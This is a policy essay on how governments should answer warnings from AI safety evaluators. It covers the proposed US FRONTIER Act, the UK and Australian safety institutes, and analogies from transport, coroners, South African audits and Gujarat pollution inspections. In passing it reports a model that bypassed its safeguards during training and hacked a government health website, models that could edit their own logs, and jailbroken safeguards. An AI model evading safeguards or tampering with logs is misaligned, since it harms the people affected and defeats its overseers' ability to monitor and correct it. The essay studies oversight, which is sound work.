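Section 5 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has the IVO refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary "for consideration of an emergency order". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from one of the sponsors, describes the step in much the same words. Neither section 5 nor section 8, which governs the orders, limits how long the Secretary may take to consider the referral. The Secretary doesn't have to acknowledge the referral or tell the IVO the result.

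A developer that asks the Secretary to lift an order gets a decision within 14 days, with written reasons if the answer is no. The bill sets many other deadlines too, so it is odd that the evaluator that asked for the order is promised neither a decision by a set date nor reasons for a refusal. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing or lifting an order, but not before declining to issue one. The Under Secretary receives the IVO's full reports, so the Secretary could turn down a referral without talking to the official who knows most about it.

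The bill allows the Secretary to put off a decision indefinitely. The drafters may have assumed that nobody who received a credible warning of catastrophe would need a deadline. That is probably right if a model is already attacking a power station. It is less safe to assume if the evidence comes from a few ambiguous tests, the model earns its developer $10 billion a year, and the Secretary's staff want another week to think, because waiting is then easier than deciding.

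### Who would notice a refusal?

If the Secretary declines a referral, possibly nobody outside the department and the IVO would find out. Under section 8, the Secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of any emergency order within three days, and must report to them twice a year on "the exercise of authority under this section". The bill's list of what this report should include covers orders, hearings, court cases and changes to the department's methods for assessing risk, but not referrals. Declining a referral is not obviously an exercise of authority either, though a conscientious Secretary might mention refusals anyway.

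Neither of the bill's other reports has to count the IVOs' referrals. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the data anonymised and aggregated. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on the market for IVOs, including how many there are and how independent they seem.

In the hypothetical case described earlier, an IVO referred a model on 22 March 2030 because it was attacking an electricity company. Suppose the Secretary does nothing. The supplemental report the IVO filed that week discusses whether the danger is imminent, but the bill requires developers to publish only ordinary reports. The next ordinary report is due by July, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version. The public might therefore learn in August that the IVO considered the safeguards inadequate. It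 still might not learn that the IVO had asked for an emergency order in March.

One clause might let state attorneys general see the referral too. They may opt in to receive "referrals pursuant to subsection (p)", and subsection (p) contains both the 72-hour duty and the permission to refer lesser violations. Read literally, the clause would give them a copy of every warning about an imminent catastrophe. The drafters more likely meant only the lesser violations, since a state attorney general can sue over those but cannot suspend a model. Under the literal reading, the attorneys general would be well placed to notice if the Secretary did not respond, but they could do little except ask about it.

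Journalists might also be able to obtain a referral under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption of IVO reports from the act applies only to material that IVOs disclose to the Under Secretary, so it may not cover a referral, which goes to the Secretary. But a journalist would need to know that the referral existed, and officials could still withhold much of it under the act's ordinary exemptions for trade secrets and classified information.

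### Could a court make the Secretary decide?

As the bill stands, the Secretary probably does not have to answer an evaluator's report. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, requires them to finish matters within a reasonable time and lets courts compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited that power to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. Section 8 says the Secretary "may" issue an order, so a court probably could not compel one.

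An IVO would do no better by treating the silence as a refusal and challenging the refusal in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs for lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An IVO would also have to show that the Secretary's inaction had injured it, which would be difficult because the inaction would have let its client keep its best product on the market.

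A deadline would change the first of these answers. If the bill required a decision within 14 days, making one would be a specific action required by law, so a court could order the Secretary to decide but could not dictate what the decision should be.

### UK AISI can warn ministers

UK AISI is a well-resourced evaluator inside the British government, with no dedicated statute. It can brief ministers at any time, but no law requires them to reply, and they have few powers to act even if they agree with it.

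The government of Keir Starmer earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing would have meant that an act of Parliament established the institute and defined its job, so that a minister could not quietly close it or change its purpose. It would not by itself have given the institute a right to answers.

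By February 2026 the government had become less keen on giving the institute a statutory footing. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether he still planned to do so, pointing out that testers had broken through the safeguards of every system covered by the institute's December 2025 report. Narayan replied that the institute had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world and that he had seen no reason to reform its design, but would keep the question under review. The exchange appears in the transcript of his evidence, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

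At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked which British regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan named the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other regulators check compliance after release. He thought this arrangement, combined with UK AISI's testing before release, was an appropriate starting position. In practice, if the institute found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, the minister could do little more than contact the company. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from April, describes the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions.

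Later events weakened Narayan's defence of voluntary access. Later in 2026 the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. UK AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, because the developers and their models are mostly in America, but the episode shows how little the institute can insist on.

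Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

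The business committee proposes that ministers set the limits on acceptable risk, UK AISI supply the evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits, with powers to pause training, prohibit deployment or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also argues against making UK AISI a regulator, and would make it an independent technical body instead. Companies may speak more freely to a scientist than to someone who can fine them. But separating the roles leaves a step between a finding and the decision on whether to act, and the ten gaps the business committee lists do not include the lack of a duty to answer UK AISI's warnings.

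Ministers need not respond to UK AISI's findings, but by long-standing convention the government replies to a select committee's report within two months. Ministers must therefore respond in writing to MPs on these committees who complain that nobody has to act on the findings.

No government AI bill had appeared by the autumn. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged it unlikely to get far without government support. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

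In October he went further, promising to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to help identify, report and review serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The same month's budget gave UK AISI an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money should help the institute find more faults, but ministers can still leave its findings unanswered.

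### A letter that the Prime Minister did answer

Ministers sometimes answer a warning very quickly even when they have no duty to. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thought, though it was very uncertain, that AI abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

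Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Burnham gave the letter a better reception than most advisers can expect, but he already wanted to talk about the subject, and the letter raised a general concern without asking him to restrict a particular company's product. The institute published it at his request. A better test of whether ministers need a duty to answer would be a letter warning that a named model was unsafe, sent in the week its developer was due to announce a large British investment.

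### Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia announced its own institute in late 2025 and gave it a similar advisory role. Under the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, part of its national AI plan, the institute is to monitor and test AI systems, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators. Existing regulators remain responsible for dealing with harms in their own fields and are supposed to tell the institute about any gaps they find in the law.

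In their announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Under the plan, however, it only supports the regulators that ensure compliance. Neither document requires a minister or regulator to answer the institute's advice.

The arrangement could work well for harms that clearly belong to one regulator. For example, if the institute found that a shopping assistant misled its users, the consumer regulator could take the case. It is less clear who would take a more unusual case. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, as the Straits Times reported. Privacy officials, cybersecurity officials and the police could each reasonably regard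 only part of that incident as their responsibility. If the institute sent all of them a report on the model's underlying fault, each could wait for another to reply. A duty to answer would help here only if it fell on one named person.

### Three duties to answer

The best-known duty of this kind concerns the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Like an outside AI evaluator, the NTSB can recommend a new safety rule but cannot make one. Since the 1970s, federal law has required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must give a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the answer.

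The NTSB then grades the answer. It can keep a recommendation open and label the response unacceptable in its public database until the department improves its response or the board stops pursuing the recommendation. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted a little over 80% of its recommendations.

The 80% adoption rate is impressive, but the response duty can't account for all of it. The duty covers only recommendations to the Secretary, whereas the 80% also includes those to airlines, manufacturers and states. The NTSB decides what counts as adoption, and it may avoid making recommendations that nobody would accept. It also publishes its recommendations after fatal accidents, when refusing is most embarrassing.

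The figure also doesn't show how long some recommendations took to carry out. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended technology that can stop a train automatically when its driver makes a mistake. Congress did not require railways to install it until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and they finished at the end of 2020. The response duty was in force for most of that time.

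Coroners in England and Wales have a weaker system. A coroner who investigates a death and thinks similar deaths could follow must send a report to whoever might be able to prevent them, such as a hospital, a company or a government minister. The recipient must reply within 56 days, unless the coroner extends the deadline, but there is no penalty for not replying. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

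Many recipients seem not to reply. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 of these reports from July 2013 to February 2022. The reports called for 1,245 replies, and 51% of them were missing from the judiciary's website, where replies should normally appear. Some of the missing replies may have been sent but not published, so the true share of recipients who did not reply is probably lower. The response rate is still poor for a legal duty that a recipient can meet by writing a letter. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing a list of recipients who had failed to reply.

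Ministers answer the Climate Change Committee's reports but often do little else about them. The committee is an independent body that advises the British government on cutting emissions. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it reports to Parliament on the government's progress by 30 June each year, and ministers must respond to its points by 15 October. They usually respond at length, though sometimes late. In 2024, when an election had also delayed the committee's report, the response came in December.

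In 2019 the committee reviewed 25 headline actions it had called for a year earlier. The government had completed one, and ten had not seen even partial progress. A year is a short time for work such as insulating millions of houses, so a high completion rate was not to be expected. Still, ministers had done very little of what the committee had recommended, even though they had answered its previous report.

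| Adviser | Who must answer | Deadline | What the answer must contain | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | US Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Acceptance with a timetable, or reasons for refusing | A little over 80% of recommendations adopted, counting all recipients |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Whoever the coroner thinks can prevent further deaths | 56 days | Action with a timetable, or reasons for doing nothing | 51% of expected replies unpublished in medicine-related cases, 2013–2022 |
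| Climate Change Committee | UK government | 15 October each year | A response to the points raised | Replies every year; one of 25 headline actions completed between 2018 and 2019 |

The three results measure different things, so they don't show which duty is best. They do suggest that recipients are more likely to answer a body that deals with them repeatedly and follows up in public. The NTSB and the Climate Change Committee do both with the same government offices year after year, while a coroner may write to a care home only once. The same few IVOs would keep sending referrals to a single Secretary, who would probably obey a duty to answer, though it is much less certain that the Secretary would also act.

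### What a duty to answer can and cannot do

The most useful effect of a duty to answer is that a report can't be left without a decision. A Secretary who has to sign either an order or a refusal by a deadline will ask staff for advice beforehand, and someone will have to read the evaluator's finding, even if it is deep in the report.

Having to give reasons also makes some refusals harder. A Secretary might refuse to suspend a model because the President likes its developer, but would have to give a different reason in writing. Engineers can check a claim that the evidence is weak, and the IVO can test a claim that the developer has already fixed the fault.

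The correspondence then becomes a record. A new Secretary can see from it what the last one knew, and after an accident, investigators can find out who received a warning and what they did about it. Officials know this when they write the answer, so they probably take more care, but they may also have lawyers write it.

A duty to respond does not give the minister any new powers, which matters especially in Britain. If UK AISI reported that an unreleased model was too dangerous to launch, the minister might have to reply that no existing law allowed the government to stop it. That reply would be uncomfortable to give and a strong argument for the bill that the committees want, but the developer could still launch the model.

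The duty to answer also doesn't make a reluctant minister competent or brave. A department can meet any deadline by writing "we have noted this recommendation and will keep it under review". The case of automatic train brakes shows that an adviser with a public database, a legal right to answers and an excellent reputation can still wait decades for action.

### A duty for AI referrals

A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act would be enough to entitle the IVO to an answer. The bill already sets deadlines of 72 hours, 14 days, seven days and three days for other steps, and the same periods would suit this one. They might work as follows for the invented referral of 22 March 2030.

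| Step | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary sends a first answer: an order, a refusal, or a request for specific further evidence | 72 hours from the referral | 25 March |
| Secretary makes a final decision and gives the IVO written reasons | 14 days from the referral | 5 April |
| Secretary sends the referral and the decision to the congressional committees in confidence | 3 days from the decision | 8 April |
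| IVO states whether the reasons given for a refusal are sound | 7 days from the decision | 12 April |
| Secretary publishes a redacted version of a refusal | 6 months from the decision | 5 October |

The first deadline matters most, because an imminent catastrophe could happen within two weeks. The Secretary need not settle every question by that deadline, because a provisional order could restrict the model while staff examined the evidence.

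The amendment should make the Secretary choose among specific reasons for a refusal, because each calls for a different next step. If the Secretary doubts the evidence, the Under Secretary can use her existing power to order another assessment and see whether it confirms the result. If the Secretary accepts the evidence but thinks the danger isn't imminent, the Secretary should explain what would make it imminent, and the IVO can watch for that. If the developer has promised a repair, the answer should include a date for checking it.

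Congress would also have to decide what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline. The toughest rule would suspend the model automatically. This would give the Secretary a strong reason to answer on time, but courts would probably object if a private company's referral alone could take a product off the market. A milder rule would send the unanswered referral straight to the congressional committees. This would cost almost nothing, and it would still encourage most Secretaries to answer, because they would rather explain a decision than explain why they hadn't made one.

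The IVO's comment on the refusal is modelled on the NTSB's grading of responses. It would stop a vague answer from closing the matter, and could be as short as a page. The bill already has IVOs give a second opinion on developers' plans, so asking them for one on the government's reasons would be a modest extension. An IVO might hesitate to criticise the department that licenses it, which is one reason to send the comment to Congress as well.

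British ministers could adopt most of this without legislation. The Prime Minister could promise to answer any written warning from UK AISI about a specific model within 14 days and to show the exchange to a parliamentary committee in confidence. A later Prime Minister could drop the promise, but that would at least attract attention. Australia could do the same and name one minister to collect the regulators' answers.

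### Objections about secrecy

Publishing a refusal could be dangerous, because criminals might learn that a particular model can help them attack power stations and that the government has left it running. Even a bare statement that the Secretary received one referral this spring could cause trouble. There may be only a handful of very large developers, so investors would guess which one the referral concerned, and they could be wrong.

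The six-month delay partly addresses this. By then the developer has usually repaired the fault or replaced the model. If it hasn't, the Secretary could postpone publication again, with the committees' knowledge. The bill already lets the Secretary redact final orders before publishing them, and the same rules could apply to refusals. For the most sensitive cases, the Secretary might publish only a yearly total.

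Giving the details to legislators is easier to defend. Section 8 already lets the Secretary put classified material in an annex when notifying the committees of an order, so Congress would need no new system for handling secrets about refusals. Legislators sometimes leak, but the bill already accepts that risk for orders, and a leak about an order could reveal just as much about a model's dangers as a leak about a refusal.

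A developer might also object that a referral is only an accusation, and that publishing one the government rejected would be unfair. This is a good reason to leave out the developer's name where possible, but a weaker reason to keep the referral from Congress, since a well-reasoned rejection would help clear the developer.

### Objections about workload

The department might not have enough staff to answer evaluators' reports. The bill's text largely supports the complaint in the title of a forum post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill mentions the Under Secretary in a definition, but no section describes the Under Secretary's office, sets its size or funds it. Developers' fees cover only the cost of keeping the register of their names and owners.

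The work this duty would add depends on how often IVOs make referrals. If two specialists each need three days to prepare an answer, the 260 referrals a year imagined earlier would take 1,560 working days, or about seven full-time staff. Ten referrals a year would take 60 working days, about a quarter of one person's time. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that the work would be manageable unless IVOs started to refer everything. In that case the office would have a serious problem with or without a deadline, but Congress could at least see it from the number of unanswered referrals.

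A stronger version of the objection is that deadlines make officials answer badly. An official with five referrals due on Friday can most easily meet the deadline by refusing all five in similar words. The 72-hour stage reduces this risk by letting the Secretary ask for more evidence, though officials could abuse this option by always asking. Congress could allow only one request per referral.

The duty should also stay narrow for the same reason. If the Secretary had to answer every recommendation in every IVO report, staff would spend their time responding to minor ones, such as changes to the wording of a developer's training manual, and might overlook an urgent referral. The duty should begin with the 72-hour referrals, because in those cases an independent expert has already concluded that the danger is catastrophic and imminent.

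## Do reports achieve more when binding powers stand behind them?

Reports probably achieve more with binding powers behind them, but the improvement is slower and smaller than the powers suggest on paper. South Africa's Auditor-General, who audits public bodies, gained binding powers in 2019 over officials who ignored audit findings. By 2026, municipalities had resolved about half of the serious cases the auditor had raised, though their finances were still generally poor. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator that already had strong powers doubled its inspections of some factories. The factories polluted almost as much as before, apparently because the regulator kept its costly penalties for the worst offenders.

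Neither case fully answers the question. South Africa changed the auditor's powers, but there was no comparison group. The Gujarat case did have one, but only the number of inspections changed, not the regulator's powers.

### South Africa's escalating powers

Before 2019, the Auditor-General could only report problems and recommend improvements, and officials could largely decide for themselves how to respond. Corruption Watch's *No more ignoring the AG's recommendations* reports that the share of clean audits at national level fell from 30% to 23% in the 2017–18 financial year, mainly because officials disregarded the auditor's recommendations. In the same year, fruitless and wasteful expenditure, which reasonable care would have avoided, more than tripled to 2.5 billion rand.

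Parliament responded with the *Public Audit Amendment Act, 2018* (Government Gazette, 2018), which took effect in April 2019. The Act defines a *material irregularity* as a breach of the law, fraud, theft or a breach of fiduciary duty that an audit uncovers. The wrongdoing must have caused, or be likely to cause, a material financial loss to the state, the misuse or loss of an important public resource, or substantial harm to a public body or the public.

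The definition requires wrongdoing as well as harm, so the process resembles a compliance audit with penalties. An AI version would cover a developer that broke a legally binding promise to review its logs, if the consequences were serious enough, but probably not one that reviewed them as promised while the model could edit them.

The auditor first notifies the *accounting officer*, the top administrator of the department or municipality, who can choose how to fix the problem. If the response is inadequate, the auditor can put recommendations with a deadline in the audit report. She can also refer a suspected irregularity to another public body, such as the police or an environmental regulator, which must tell her the progress and outcome of its investigation.

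The act then requires the auditor to check whether the accounting officer has carried out the recommendations and, if not, to take binding remedial action. If the state has lost money, this must include an instruction to work out the loss and recover it from whoever was responsible. An accounting officer who disobeys that instruction faces a *certificate of debt*, which makes the officer personally liable for the money. Before it is issued, the officer can object in writing and then in person to an advisory panel. The auditor sends the certificate to the relevant legislature and to the responsible politician, such as the mayor, who must collect the debt.

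The certificate applies only to financial losses. If a municipality lets sewage run into a river, the auditor can give binding instructions or call in the environmental authorities, but she can't make the manager pay for the harm. AI safety failures would often be more like the sewage spill than like a financial loss.

### How often the auditor has gone further than a notification

The municipal figures are the most complete. They come from the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes* (June 2026), which covers the period since April 2019.

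| Stage | Municipal cases |
|---|---|
| Auditor identifies a material irregularity | 516 |
| Auditor uses her expanded powers, or is deciding whether to | 158 |
| Auditor has started the certificate process but not issued a certificate | 3 |
| Auditor issues a certificate of debt | 1 |
| Case resolved, at whatever stage | 261 |

Of the 516 irregularities, 305 involved financial losses estimated at R10.23 billion in total. Another 110 were causing substantial harm to the public, mostly through polluted water and badly run landfill sites. Municipalities had recovered, were recovering or had avoided losing an estimated R1.69 billion, roughly $100 million.

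SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability* reports that R2.41 billion in losses was prevented or recovered in South Africa's national and provincial government. TimesLIVE's *Unimpressed AG warns of minimal progress in audit outcomes* (2026) reports 161 irregularities at those two levels, with estimated losses of R9.1 billion. The Star reported in October 2025 that, across all levels of government, the auditor had referred 99 of 738 irregularities to law enforcement agencies.

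South Africa's Auditor-General took six and a half years to issue the first certificate making an official personally liable for a loss. In June 2018, a district municipality in North West province hired a company to deliver water by tanker during a drought. The company charged for too many hours and kilometres for three financial years, according to *The Auditor-General's new teeth in action*, a commentary from the Dullah Omar Institute, a South African research institute. The municipal manager accepted the auditor's findings but neither stopped the overcharging nor recovered the money. In late 2025, Auditor-General Tsakani Maluleke made him personally liable for R4.6 million, about $270,000, plus interest.

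That is a frightening sum for one official, but the institute expects the municipality to be slow to collect it, as is often the case with court debts in South Africa. The institute also points out that the mayors and councillors who influence contracts face no such liability, even though municipal managers often work under political pressure.

A manager can also avoid the debt by leaving before the auditor issues a certificate, though not by leaving afterwards. The successor then normally gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. According to the institute, some municipalities have exploited these rules by rotating their managers.

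Referrals can also be delayed. The Special Investigating Unit (SIU), which investigates corruption and recovers public money, can take up a case from the auditor only after the President issues a proclamation. By May 2026 it had received 32 of the auditor's cases, finished eight and was actively investigating nine, according to Parliament of South Africa (2026). It had recovered a little over R6.3 million. The parliamentary committee that oversees the auditor complained of delays in issuing proclamations, which the justice department blamed partly on a lack of staff.

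Environmental referrals show a similar pattern. In January 2024, the auditor notified the municipality of Nketoana that one of its treatment works was spilling raw sewage into the Vals River. The municipality did not take appropriate action, and in April 2025 the auditor referred the case to the national water department, which was still investigating when AGSA published its report. Other referrals have led to criminal cases, but pollution can continue for years while the process runs.

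### What the totals count

The headline sums overstate how well the process has worked. In 2024, the auditor's office announced that it had recovered or prevented losses of R3.47 billion across government. According to Parliament of South Africa (2024), officials had actually recovered R1.55 billion of this and were still trying to recover R1.14 billion. The remaining R0.78 billion is necessarily a guess at what the state would otherwise have lost.

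A case can be classed as "resolved" without the state getting its money back. Umgeni Water Board, a public utility, paid R2.15 million in interest because it paid its bills late. AGSA (2024) classed the case as resolved after the board investigated and tightened its procedures for approving payments. Those steps were sensible, but they would not recover the interest.

Mondaq raises the legal objection that the act doesn't define a *material* loss. The auditor must use professional judgement to decide which losses count, so the totals depend on how strict the auditor is. The auditor also decides whether an official's response is good enough, so the main statistics about the process come from the office that runs it.

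The share of resolved cases can rise while the backlog grows. A year before the June 2026 report, municipalities had resolved 48% of 446 irregularities, according to Daily Investor, which left about 232 open. By the time of that report, they had resolved 51% of a larger total, and 255 were open. The larger backlog doesn't necessarily mean that municipalities were behaving worse, because auditors may have found more irregularities.

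Overall audit results have improved in some places but not others. The number of municipalities whose records were too poor for the auditor to form an opinion fell from 35 in 2019–20 to eight in 2024–25. The share of municipalities that submitted their accounts on time rose from 92% to 98% between 2021–22 and 2024–25. AGSA partly credits the material irregularity process for both improvements, along with support and pressure from national and provincial government.

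But 57% of municipalities had the same overall audit result in 2024–25 as four years earlier, and only 15% had a clean audit. AGSA concludes that the process is "not yet having the desired impact" in local government. The new powers seem to have worked best on clear duties with deadlines, such as submitting accounts, and they have done much less to make municipalities competent.

### Did the threat or the punishment do the work?

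Most of the benefit so far seems to have come from the threat of the auditor's expanded powers. Of the 261 resolved cases, at least 103 ended before she used those powers or considered using them. That minimum assumes that municipalities resolved all 158 cases in which she used or was considering them. Many of those are still open, so the true number is probably higher.

The amounts recovered support the same conclusion. In late 2025, Maluleke put the total recovery across government at R4.5 billion, according to The Citizen's *Auditor-General's war on waste and corruption yields R4.5bn*. The SIU's recoveries and the first certificate, if the manager pays it in full, come to about R11 million, or 0.2% of that total. The comparison is a little unfair to investigators, because fraud cases take years and the larger total probably includes losses prevented and money not yet recovered. Nobody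 seems to have published how much money the auditor's binding instructions brought in.

One case in AGSA's 2024 presentation shows how a threat might work. In March 2017, the Department of Basic Education paid in advance for bulk materials and didn't receive materials of equivalent value. The problem was still unresolved more than four years later, in July 2021, when the auditor notified the department of a material irregularity, which meant that somebody might be held personally responsible. Within 20 months, by March 2023, the department had recovered R21.6 million.

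AGSA's *Material irregularities in national and provincial government* (2022) reports that a "culture of inaction" was starting to shift as officials responded to notifications. In some cases, the notification may have worked simply by bringing an old problem to a busy official's attention. But officials had been receiving audit findings for years and disregarding many of them before 2019, when the possible consequences changed. The auditor's office also designed the process to prompt officials to act. Masia (2026), in slides explaining it, defines success as swift action by the officials in charge, not as the number of punishments.

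Binding powers are not always necessary. The NTSB gets a little over 80% of its recommendations adopted without them. But airlines share its interest in preventing crashes, while a manager who has overpaid a contractor may not want anyone to investigate further.

A threat also loses its effect if nobody expects the auditor to carry it out. The North West manager had received warnings for years, and at that time no official had ever received a certificate. AGSA now lists slow responses to notifications, recommendations and even binding instructions among the main reasons for the disappointing results. When the auditor escalates a case to mayors or provincial leaders, they rarely act.

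It is too early to know whether the first certificate has made the threat credible again. In September 2026, about ten months after the certificate, the auditor told MPs that the Department of Defence had taken no appropriate action on five of its seven irregularities, according to The Citizen's *Defence entities take years to address stagnant R25 billion financial waste*. Defence officials may have thought that a certificate about a water contract in a rural district had little to do with them.

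The following month, her office reported that provincial health departments still had the same faults. According to The Citizen's *Auditor-general flags weak accountability as health sector audit outcomes slip*, the office concluded that the health sector knew what it needed to fix but did not consistently fix it. If that is right, more audits alone would not help much.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

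*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in Gujarat that tested something close to this question. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. India's pollution limits are strict on paper, and the regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. But it inspected many plants less often than its own rules required.

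The researchers chose some of the plants at random for extra inspections and left the others to the regulator's usual routine. The extra visits doubled the selected plants' inspection rate. Because the selection was random and not up to the regulator, any later difference between the two groups should be due to the extra visits.

In a 2014 working paper on the trial, the researchers reported that inspectors were more than twice as likely to cite plants in the treatment group for breaking pollution standards. However, the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on these plants than on the others. A few more plants came within the limits, but average pollution did not fall significantly.

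This happened because the regulator mostly saved severe penalties for extreme polluters, such as plants emitting at least five times the legal limit, and the random visits found few of those. If a plant at twice the limit gets three visits a year instead of one, its owner collects three citations instead of one and still pays almost nothing. Installing and running cleaner equipment would cost a lot more. The working paper estimated that an average visit cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, because treatment visits were less likely to catch an extreme violation.

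The regulator usually concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those might get ten a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a mathematical model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

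The same model suggested that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would still cut emissions. More information helped when it led the regulator to plants it was willing to punish, but changed little when it concerned plants the regulator would have left alone anyway.

The trial also can't show what inspectors with no powers would have achieved, because every plant faced the same possible penalties and the owners of the dirtiest ones had good reason to fear a visit. New York City's hiring-software audits are closer to that case, since the law attached no consequence to a bad result, but nobody ran them as an experiment.

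The FRONTIER Act could create the same problem as in Gujarat. An IVO would report on each very large developer at least every six months, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. A developer with poor but not obviously catastrophic safeguards would be in the same position as the plant at twice the limit. Doubling the reports to one every three months would give the Under Secretary more to read, but ignoring the reports would be no riskier for the developer.

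### A few rich companies instead of many factories

There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so regulating them avoids part of Gujarat's problem. A regulator with 960 plants can waste inspections on clean ones, but one with five companies can inspect them all regularly. It still has to choose what to examine inside each company, which may have dozens of model versions and internal projects. An evaluator could test the public chatbot while the dangerous model runs on an internal server, which would waste the test in much the same way as inspecting a clean factory.

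Developers are also much better able to comply than many South African municipalities. In Nketoana, almost half the posts in the finance unit were vacant at the end of the year, and threatening an office can't make it do work it lacks the staff to do. Frontier developers have highly skilled engineers, so if a developer left its logs editable after a warning, it would usually be because the repair was expensive or the developer disagreed with the evaluator. A credible penalty should have more effect on that sort of refusal than on a staff shortage.

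But money and expertise also make it easier to fight an auditor's findings. Four of South Africa's eight big-city governments, which have more resources than most municipalities, formally disputed the auditor's latest findings, which delayed three of the audits. An AI developer could afford better lawyers than any of those cities, and its engineers could probably find a flaw in almost any safety test.

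Penalties that deter a municipal manager may not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The certificate of debt avoids this problem by making an individual pay instead of the institution. The closest equivalent among the American measures described earlier is the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for wilfully breaking an emergency order. They would apply only after an order, so they would put no pressure on an executive who merely ignored an IVO's recommendation.

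The evaluators would be in a much weaker position than South Africa's auditor-general. Her office has constitutional protection, and it employed 4,240 people and carried out 983 audits in the year covered by Business Day's *Auditor-general battles R518m in outstanding municipal audit fees as distress deepens* (2025). Judging by the headline, even this office has trouble collecting fees from the bodies it audits. An IVO would be a private company that depended on one or two clients, and the government office that received its reports might have only a few specialists.

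The biggest difference between auditors and inspectors and AI evaluators may be in what they can measure. An auditor can compare a water company's invoices with the distances its lorries drove, and an inspector can compare a sample from a chimney with a legal limit. Even with figures like these, South Africa took more than seven years to get from the water contract to a certificate. An AI evaluator would have to prove to a regulator that a model might cause a disaster, with no agreed way of measuring the risk. South Africa can recover some of its money years later, but the damage from an AI catastrophe might be permanent.

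## Who holds the evaluator to account?

Evaluators answer mostly to the developers that hire them. Developers choose and pay their auditors under AISMA, and would do so under the FRONTIER Act. Both texts forbid fees that depend on an audit's results, but neither stops a developer from replacing an auditor it dislikes. A trial in Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can badly distort audit results. Auditors working for factories there reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The auditors became much more honest once someone other than the factories chose them, paid them and checked their work.

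Officials have to trust an evaluator because they usually can't repeat its work. An Under Secretary with a handful of engineers would have to rely largely on the IVO's report to decide whether a model was dangerous. She would leave the model running if the IVO had been too lenient with its client, and the government might suspend a useful product if the IVO had exaggerated. The developer's lawyers would then look for any sign of bias. In June 2026 the finding that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Nobody has shown that these interests influenced Amazon's report, but a licensed evaluator with the same interests would have had to explain them before anyone acted on its work.

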